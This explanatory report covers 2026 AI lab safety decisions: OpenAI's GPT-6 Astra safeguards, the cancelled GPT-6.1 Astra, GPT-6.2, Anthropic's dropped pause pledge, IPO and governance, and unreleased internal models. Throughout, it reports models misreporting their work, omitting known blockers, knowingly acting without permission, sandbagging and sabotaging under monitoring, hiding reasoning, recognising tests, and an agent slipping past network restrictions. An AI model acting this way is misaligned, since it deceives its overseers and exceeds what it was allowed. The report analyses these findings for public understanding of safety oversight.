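The comparison makes Astra look somewhat better than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company uses automated attackers to write such requests, which were designed to get past earlier models. But half the requests in each of these tests came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so the improvement is probably real.

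A determined criminal can also try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 83 per cent of the time. Filters outside the model make this harder, and OpenAI can block an account that keeps trying, so the model's refusals matter less than the whole system. The restriction on advanced functions probably protects better than the refusals do.

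To test Astra's own behaviour, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. It added decoys, tempting targets in the surrounding security systems that a model could attack instead of doing its task. Without customer safeguards, Sol attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. In another test, a reviewing model blocked an action by the agent, and Astra never tried to get round the block.

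A model that has learned to recognise decoys would also score zero. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI told readers to consider the results alongside signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. It was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stressed that the model did this mostly on instruction. It also reported that Astra received about half as many serious warnings as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal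 programming tasks. If the system that issued the warnings relied partly on written reasoning, some of that drop may only show that Astra revealed less in its written reasoning.

In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Mowshowitz accepted most of OpenAI's main claims about Astra but thought others were unjustified. He argued that some of the good behaviour OpenAI praised was a warning sign.

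The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model before its release, with less reassuring results. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out forbidden attacks on simulated software suppliers more than four times as often as Sol. It sometimes reasoned that it did not have permission for an action and went ahead anyway. The institute noted that it had run the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and that the model may have realised the targets were not real.

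Both results can be correct because OpenAI and the institute gave Astra different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI's decoy tests closely resembled an incident it had just spent weeks studying, while the institute's tests covered other kinds of misbehavior, so the institute's result is a better guide to how Astra might act in an unfamiliar situation. It is weaker evidence of how Astra behaves for customers, who get the model only with its safeguards on.

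OpenAI probably knew about at least some of the institute's findings when it released Astra, because the system card published that day has a section on the institute's tests of the model's behaviour. The company had a reasonable case for selling a restricted Astra, but it depended much more on the filters and monitors than on the model's good behaviour.

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* disclosed that strong automated attacks had recovered GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning 54 per cent of the time under its original safeguards, compared with 0.2 per cent for its successor, which had new ones. Private reasoning is especially useful for training a copy of a model, and the copy need not have the original's safeguards. OpenAI does not report that anyone copied Astra's abilities this way, but for about 10 weeks it sold a Critical model that was much easier to copy than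 it needed to be.

### The cancelled version

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin in San Francisco.

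*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes two main faults in the model. It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. But it was also better at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before the work is finished. Jain said it was difficult to get both right. A model that gives up at every obstacle is useless as an agent, but training it to persist can also teach it to break rules.

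The Preparedness Framework has no level for these faults. OpenAI lists a model's honesty and obedience among the evidence it can cite that a dangerous model is safe enough, so a drop in either should weaken the case for releasing a Critical model. But the framework sets no maximum rate of deception. OpenAI has not said whether the framework required the cancellation or managers decided on other grounds.

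### What OpenAI kept

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release but planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. A base model is the result of the first and usually largest stage of training, before reinforcement learning shapes much of its behaviour. OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the faults and then use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

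This is a sensible way to repair a model if the later training caused the problem. It would be less reliable if the fault came from the base model, because rewards can teach a model to hide a habit without removing it. This approach also limited what OpenAI lost by cancelling the release. In early September Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.1 already existed and that OpenAI could largely train such a version within a week. If he was right, the company had lost about a week of training and some of its October sales.

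The company could also keep running the rejected model internally. Jain said that OpenAI set a particularly high bar for releasing models to users, though it wanted its models to be safe inside the company too. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described separate safety reviews for research, use by staff and release to customers. During research, when the company knows least about how a model behaves, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. A model can therefore fail the release review and still be available to researchers. It is not publicly known whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra for ordinary work.

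OpenAI also had other products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), and at the conference it upgraded Sol, its cheaper line, to version 6.1 (Webtekno, *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*).

| Model | OpenAI's decision in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released from 3 September, with its strongest hacking functions restricted |
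| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Released in the week of 21 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled on 28 September |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Released at the developer conference that week |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Released on 17 November |

It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Sol draws on GPT-6.1 Astra. The shared version number suggests a connection, but it may mean only that OpenAI used similar training methods or finished the models at about the same time. Sol's lower price suggests it is a smaller model, and further training does not make a model smaller, so if OpenAI did copy Astra's abilities into Sol, it probably used distillation.

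A model trained on Astra's answers could learn to misreport its work as well as to program. OpenAI could test Sol for this, and may have found that Sol behaved well. The framework would also require OpenAI to examine Sol separately, because it normally exempts a distilled model from further safeguards only if the original was below the High level, and Astra was well above it. By November GPT-6.2 Sol had itself reached the Critical level in hacking.

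The cancellation did not make OpenAI more cautious about agents in general. On 29 September it added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card about dots, agents that run continuously on that model. This was consistent with the cancellation, because OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra and thought it more obedient than its successor. But an agent that is always running has more chances to exceed its permissions, and in the British tests GPT-6 Astra had sometimes done so knowingly.

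### What the decisions cost

On 29 September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's run rate was near $70 billion. A mid-August report had put it at just over $40 billion. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since they imply a rise of about 75 per cent in under seven weeks. Bloomberg reported the same day as Axios that OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

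If GPT-6.1 Astra had raised sales by 5 per cent, it would have added $3.5 billion a year to OpenAI's $70 billion run rate, or about $470 million over the seven weeks before OpenAI released a replacement. A 1 per cent fall in the company's $1.25 trillion valuation would have cost its owners $12.5 billion. Under these assumptions, cancelling the model would have made sense on financial grounds alone if releasing it added at least a 4 per cent chance of a scandal that caused such a fall.

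Cancelling GPT-6 Astra would have cost OpenAI much more, because it had no better model to sell instead and customers and investors had been hearing about this one for a month. Safeguards let the company keep most of the model's income while giving up some sales to security specialists. The two decisions seem consistent with a company that weighs danger against money, but also with one that judged the first model safe enough and the second not.

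According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), by 17 November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its share listing until the next year. The valuation was about 11 per cent lower than the figure reported in September. The cancellation probably explains little of the difference, because OpenAI had also faced a series of lawsuits in the meantime and the September figure was only what it hoped to get.

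### Why OpenAI cancelled it

OpenAI says it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not safe enough, but it may simply have been a poor product. The evidence that it was better at complex work counts against this second explanation. However, an agent that misdescribes its own work is both unsafe and a bad product, since a customer who asks it to prepare accounts needs to know which figures it checked. Companies tend to fix faults that annoy paying customers, so the decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's concern for people who don't use its products than it would be if the model had threatened only them.

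OpenAI may also have worried about its legal position. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and the model had caused damage, the company's own test results would have helped victims prove negligence. OpenAI still launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after California sued it over the attack on Hugging Face.

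The company's reputation was probably a stronger influence. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI told the New York Times that its agents had targeted websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It had also disclosed break-ins at Australia's Medicare system and a German programming forum, and more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images on photo-sharing sites. Altman had joined calls that month to slow AI development. Releasing a model known to exceed its permissions would have been hard to defend a few weeks later, particularly at a conference for the developers who would give it access to their systems.

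A more practical explanation is that OpenAI would have struggled to repair and retest the model in time for October. Shortly before the cancellation, an agent in training had got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI then paused training, testing and internal use with tools for its most capable models, though it kept selling GPT-6 Astra. This could explain why OpenAI cancelled the release instead of postponing it by a week or two. It does not explain the model's faults, which the company had already found.

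These explanations could all be true. The evidence for the faults comes only from OpenAI, but the company had little reason to invent a story about its own model deceiving people. It is reasonable to believe that the safety tests started the discussion and that it was easy to end because OpenAI had little to lose by stopping. Shelving a model with the same faults would be harder if the company had no substitute on sale.

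### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and cut the standard price by 20 per cent. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. On one programming test, GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of the new Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

GPT-6.2 Astra still had a version of one of the old faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on deception about blockers, the obstacles that keep a model from finishing its work. In a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz argues that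 similar scores are bad news because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

OpenAI had cancelled one model partly for misreporting its work, then released another that was worse in this respect than the model already on sale. The two decisions could still be consistent, since GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse. But press reports on the cancellation gave no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short or how much of the fault OpenAI had repaired. The company could settle this by publishing both models' results on the same tests.

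There is some sign that OpenAI took the faults seriously beyond this one release. On 29 October it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values (CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). These include faithfulness to what people intend, and honesty and transparency. They closely match the two things GPT-6.1 Astra got wrong. OpenAI admitted that its current models did not yet fully meet the new spec.

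Despite the cancellation, OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT on 23 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The company told Axios that its safety requirements could delay further releases.

OpenAI has since called for leading developers to agree on common thresholds and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. It argued that companies should not suffer commercially for being cautious, and cited its own September pause as an example of accepting such a loss. Common rules would make decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra easier to check, provided that someone other than the developer judged the evidence.

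## Anthropic's safety promises and its share sale, 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Dario Amodei later called on the whole industry to slow down, before Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

### The promise to pause

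The promise to pause appeared in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy assigned models AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, according to how much harm they could do, and each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay, calls the promise to pause the only commitment in the policy that bound the company, because the rest described process. Anthropic was then worth around $4 billion, so its owners had much less to lose from a pause than they do now.

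The policy contained at least one other promise, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", which would give Anthropic rules for the next level before it needed them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had not fully kept this promise when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it used because the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It also pointed out that its current policy described the abilities that would put a model at ASL-4, but that policy still lacked the early-warning tests Anthropic had promised to define.

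Anthropic dropped the promise seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, so this was not a last-minute change to get that model out. The company did little to publicize the change, which the main list of versions on its website did not mention. Readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find it.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause. Anthropic replaced it with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, goals that it publishes and grades itself against, and regular Risk Reports on its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Also on 24 February, the company opened Mythos Preview, its most capable model, to its staff. The timing may be a coincidence, but Anthropic began using the model widely under a policy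 that no longer obliged it to stop.

The change makes sense if a pause by one company does little good. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, version 3.0 lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already create. If it relies heavily on that argument, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

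Critics reply that the old promise mattered most when a rival was close. A company with a long lead can pause with little risk of being overtaken, so a promise that applies only to such a company is easy to keep. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. A close rival justifies accepting more risk only up to a point.

Anthropic deserves some credit for honesty. If its leaders no longer intended to pause while rivals went ahead, leaving the promise in place would have misled the public, its staff and its customers. But people had relied on it. Other companies had copied the policy, and some researchers presumably chose Anthropic because of it. The company cannot now expect anyone to put much weight on a new promise that would be expensive to keep.

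### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. That month he also warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the companies coordinate how quickly they make their models more capable, and that countries cooperate on the same problem. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in whatever its rivals did, but it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

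Bringing in evaluators is the easiest step, since it takes some staff time and risks embarrassing findings, while slowing down reduces sales. Outside evaluation is still worth having, because the outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face saw only what OpenAI chose to show them. The other two steps need more than one company. But Anthropic could have slowed down for a fixed period and challenged its rivals to follow, which would have tested whether they meant what they said. OpenAI had paused some of its training in August without waiting for anyone.

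Sam Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Google DeepMind's leader also joined the call for a slowdown, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety (ETV Bharat, 2026). The Swedish report *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, from Dagens PS, notes that AI companies' shares fell sharply after the essay. Investors apparently thought a slowdown was possible, or at least would be expensive.

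Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It said in the launch announcement that its call for a slower pace was mostly about models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected companies to be able to train soon. It said existing safeguards would not be enough for those models, but that Opus 5.5 was not one of them.

That explanation is consistent, but it leaves Anthropic to decide when a model has crossed the line, which may be hard to tell. Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. If the models' share of this work rises gradually, each new model will look like a small step beyond the last, and no release will seem like the one to stop.

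### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file a prospectus describing its business and the risks of investing in it before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June. Reuters saw a version in late September, and Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 list risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. They have good reason to, because investors can sue a company for leaving out a danger it knew about. The list therefore shows which risks Anthropic thought worth disclosing, but not how likely it thinks each one is.

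Anthropic admits that it may not be able to tell whether a model is safe. It wrote in the draft that models may recognise when they are being tested, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It also warned that a model may develop abilities that nobody notices until after its release. In the published version, Anthropic added that its models have become better at hiding their aims, so its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

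Anthropic decides on releases case by case, after a team has analysed how the model could help attackers. If the tests are becoming less reliable, so are these decisions, which matters for the company's safety policy as well as for its investors. The sensible response would be to leave a larger margin for error, but that usually means releasing a model later or with more restrictions.

Anthropic also tells investors why delaying releases would hurt its business. Customers use its products more when it releases new models, and it describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". That is hard to reconcile with the essay Amodei had just published, unless the whole industry slows down.

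In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of the business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If he is right, Anthropic's growth depends on the kind of model that Amodei wants the industry to approach slowly. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that the company wants investors to pay for increasingly autonomous AI even though it admits that its safety work may not keep up.

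Anthropic presents safety as good business, writing that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". Companies that buy AI for important work do have reason to prefer a careful supplier. But Anthropic also tells investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, and it does not disclose how much it spends. Earlier in September it had said that safety work used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research in one week of July. That figure is only a rough guide to its safety spending, because one week may not be typical and salaries are left out.

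Customers will pay more for a model that doesn't delete their files or leak their data, but they have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Anthropic's statement is therefore probably right about everyday reliability but doubtful about the largest dangers.

A safety failure at another company could also hurt Anthropic's brand. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any advanced AI "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", along with a public backlash and sweeping regulation. This shared risk lends some support to the argument that holding back achieves little when a rival will release a similar model anyway. It also gives Anthropic a selfish reason to want strict rules for everyone.

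Anthropic tells investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It also warns that it might have to withdraw or retrain a model customers were already using, "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

### Computing bills that do not stop

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, a Kenyan summary of the prospectus, attributes $72.4 billion of the company's $80.7 billion net loss to changes in the estimated value of notes and similar instruments, which used no cash. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. Revenue rose another 45 per cent in the third quarter,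 to $16.8 billion.

To train and run its models, Anthropic has signed long contracts for computing power:

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | Up to $114.5 billion | Through 2033 |

Press totals for Anthropic's spending commitments range from $475 billion, most of which it cannot cancel, to about $900 billion at the time of the listing. The reports probably include different contracts, and Anthropic may have signed more between reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of its third-quarter revenue.

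Most companies can buy less when their sales fall. Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing power whether or not it releases a new model, so nearly every dollar of lost sales comes out of profit. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 per cent, so if sales had been 11 per cent lower and costs the same, it would have made no profit.

Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Anthropic's bill from SpaceXAI for computing power over 90 days would be about $9 billion. But Anthropic could still use that computing power for existing customers or research, so the delay would cost it only the extra sales the new model would have brought in. Anthropic could afford that, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion already on hand, and the share sale and a private placement alongside it raised about $120 billion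 more.

The money from the share sale gives Anthropic more freedom to hold back a model, at least for a few months. But its new shareholders paid about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, a price that makes sense only if sales keep growing very fast. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, and two of them, which the Associated Press names as SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of revenue. SpaceX is also a supplier and, through xAI, a competitor. If a delay caused one of these large customers to leave, that would worry investors much more than the computing bill.

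### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this gives the board "legal latitude" to consider wider effects when deciding whether to deploy a system. Directors can refuse a profitable release without breaching their duty to shareholders, but they can also approve a risky one if they have weighed the interests on each side. OpenAI's 2025 agreement is stricter as written because it keeps investors' interests out of safety decisions.

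The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the trust was to go from choosing one of five directors to choosing three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust can now elect and remove a majority of the directors, though one of those seats needs additional approval. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a Nobel Prize-winning economist known for his work on financial crises. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

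Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters through one special share that carries no right to profits. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, need at least two of the others to agree with them. The founders keep the same voting power if they sell their ordinary shares, and the structure makes an unwanted takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

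| Who | What they decide | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether a model's risks are low enough to go ahead | The board, and also the trust if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |
| Board | Supervision of the company, with a committee on safety | The trust chooses most of its members |
| Trust | Election and removal of most directors | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
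| Founders | Most other shareholder votes | They do not choose the trust's directors |
| Public shareholders | Very little against the founders' wishes | Strict conditions for enforcing the trust |

Employees other than the founders also get a special class of share, which carries votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. This would give them a legal way to do what OpenAI's staff did in 2023 by threatening to resign. The trust would therefore be weakest when the founders and employees agree, for example if nearly all of them wanted to release a profitable model that the trustees thought too dangerous.

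Shareholders cannot easily enforce the trust's terms in court. Sharma reports that, to sue, an investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the company's market value soon after the listing, that stake would cost on the order of $100 billion. The trustees and the founders have separate rights to enforce the terms, but almost no outsider could do so if they chose not to.

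This structure protects Anthropic and its founders equally from shareholders who want a model released sooner and from those who think the founders are being reckless. Whether it makes the company safer therefore depends mostly on the founders' judgement and on whether the trustees will use their power against them. Sharma asks how the company would settle a dispute between management, the board and the trust. No such dispute has become public, so nobody outside Anthropic knows.

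### Whether Anthropic would bear the cost

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with models' behaviour as ordinary. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

Anthropic warns investors that it may act against their interests. It says its safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes its warning of decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests and business performance". Anthropic adds that such decisions could lower the value of its shares.

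Both readings can be right, because Anthropic says that it may bear such costs but not when it must. The warning is still useful because investors will find it hard to claim that they weren't told of the risk if the company one day withholds a model and the share price falls. A promise to pause under stated conditions would have given them more information, but Anthropic had removed that promise from its policy eight months before it filed the prospectus.

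Anthropic's actions are better evidence than either reading of the prospectus. Holding back Mythos Preview probably cost the company some sales, as did its refusal to let the Defense Department use Claude without limits, after which President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September an appeals panel upheld the department's designation of the company as a risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and warns that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends. But the refusal concerned how others could use a model, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would stop using or selling a profitable model that was itself behaving dangerously.

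Some safety advocates no longer give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. In the week of the listing, an open letter urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. The founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares to charity. The pledge weakens their personal reason to chase profit, but founders who want to fund good causes will also prefer a high share price.

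### The share price

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its initial range of $70 to $78. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. Amodei said at the Nasdaq that the listing "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

| Date | Share price | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Offer price |
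| 19 November | $97.17 | Opened at $111.50 and reached $115.10 |
| 24 November | $81.91 | First close below the offer price |
| 25 November | $82.79 | Fell to $73.85 during the day |
| 27 November | $91.88 | |
| 30 November | $106.45 | |
| 1 December | About $112 | During trading, above the first day's opening price |

The prices from 24 to 27 November come from *Anthropic Aktie*, a German market report. The other closing prices after the first day come from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026).

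There is no good evidence that these movements reflected investors' judgment of Anthropic's safety record or governance. On the day the shares first fell below $83, Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the cause was not immediately clear. Other technology shares were falling too, partly because investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off soon enough and partly because of a leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia. CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth more than $280 million the day after the debut, and attributes some of the pressure on the price to those sales. The shares fell by a quarter and then rose by half within two weeks, probably mostly in response to the mood of the market.

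The sale shows that investors were willing to buy shares in a company that had warned them about human extinction, and to pay more than it first asked. Some may have discounted the warnings as legal caution. Others may have believed them and still thought the shares a good investment, since avoiding the shares would not protect them from a catastrophe. Funds that track market indexes may also have to buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year, whatever their managers think of the risks.

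Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so investors can react to a safety incident within minutes of hearing about it. Existing shareholders can start selling on 15 December, when up to 303 million shares become tradable. About 1.3 billion will be tradable by early February. Many of those shareholders are presumably employees, and some of those employees will have to advise on whether the next model is safe to release.

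## Unreleased models kept for the laboratories' own use, 2025 to 2026

On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published a report headlined "AI employees sound alarm: models too powerful to ever release". Its sources were more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026), the sources said both companies had models far more capable than any on sale, and that staff had found them difficult, "if not impossible", to control in tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations that satisfied the people checking them.

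Some staff thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Others thought even internal use carried considerable risk, according to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the dangers were.

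The companies' replies did not contradict the main claims. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. IBTimes UK notes that the Axios article included no response from executives to the fear that they would put profit before safety.

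### What other evidence supports

Other evidence confirms that both companies have stronger models than they sell. In August Anthropic disclosed one, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff noticed an improvement over Mythos 5 on many tasks, though a smaller one than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. By October Anthropic had also finished training Models 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI has published a measurement of an internal model that outperforms GPT-6.2.

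The claims about hidden reasoning also have some support. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at hiding their aims, and OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. But Astra mostly evaded its monitors when told to, so OpenAI's finding does not show how often an unreleased model deceives people on its own initiative.

The claim that an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis is harder to judge, but other mathematicians will eventually be able to settle it by checking the proof, which they can do without access to the model. A correct proof would show that the model can do extraordinary work, but not that it is hard to control.

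Outsiders cannot check whether executives would choose profit over safety. The sources may have been unusually worried employees. But any Anthropic employees who owned shares had a reason not to alarm investors, because they could not start selling until 15 December.

### Why a company might keep its best model

Anthropic let METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, spend 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad set of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. Staff using the strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what they had reported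 with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The estimate of 12 comes from interviews and informal polls, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Even if it is accurate, research as a whole could speed up much less. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast but didn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. That would still be very valuable to a company whose lead over its rivals may be only a few months.

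Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for programming, agentic work and generating data. Some of that data can train later models, so customers may benefit from Model 2 without using it. Because Model 2 is unreleased, rivals can't train on its answers and learn less about what is possible.

Secrecy also reduces scrutiny. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check. Withholding such a roadmap makes sense for safety, but the same reasoning would justify withholding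 almost anything important about a laboratory's progress.

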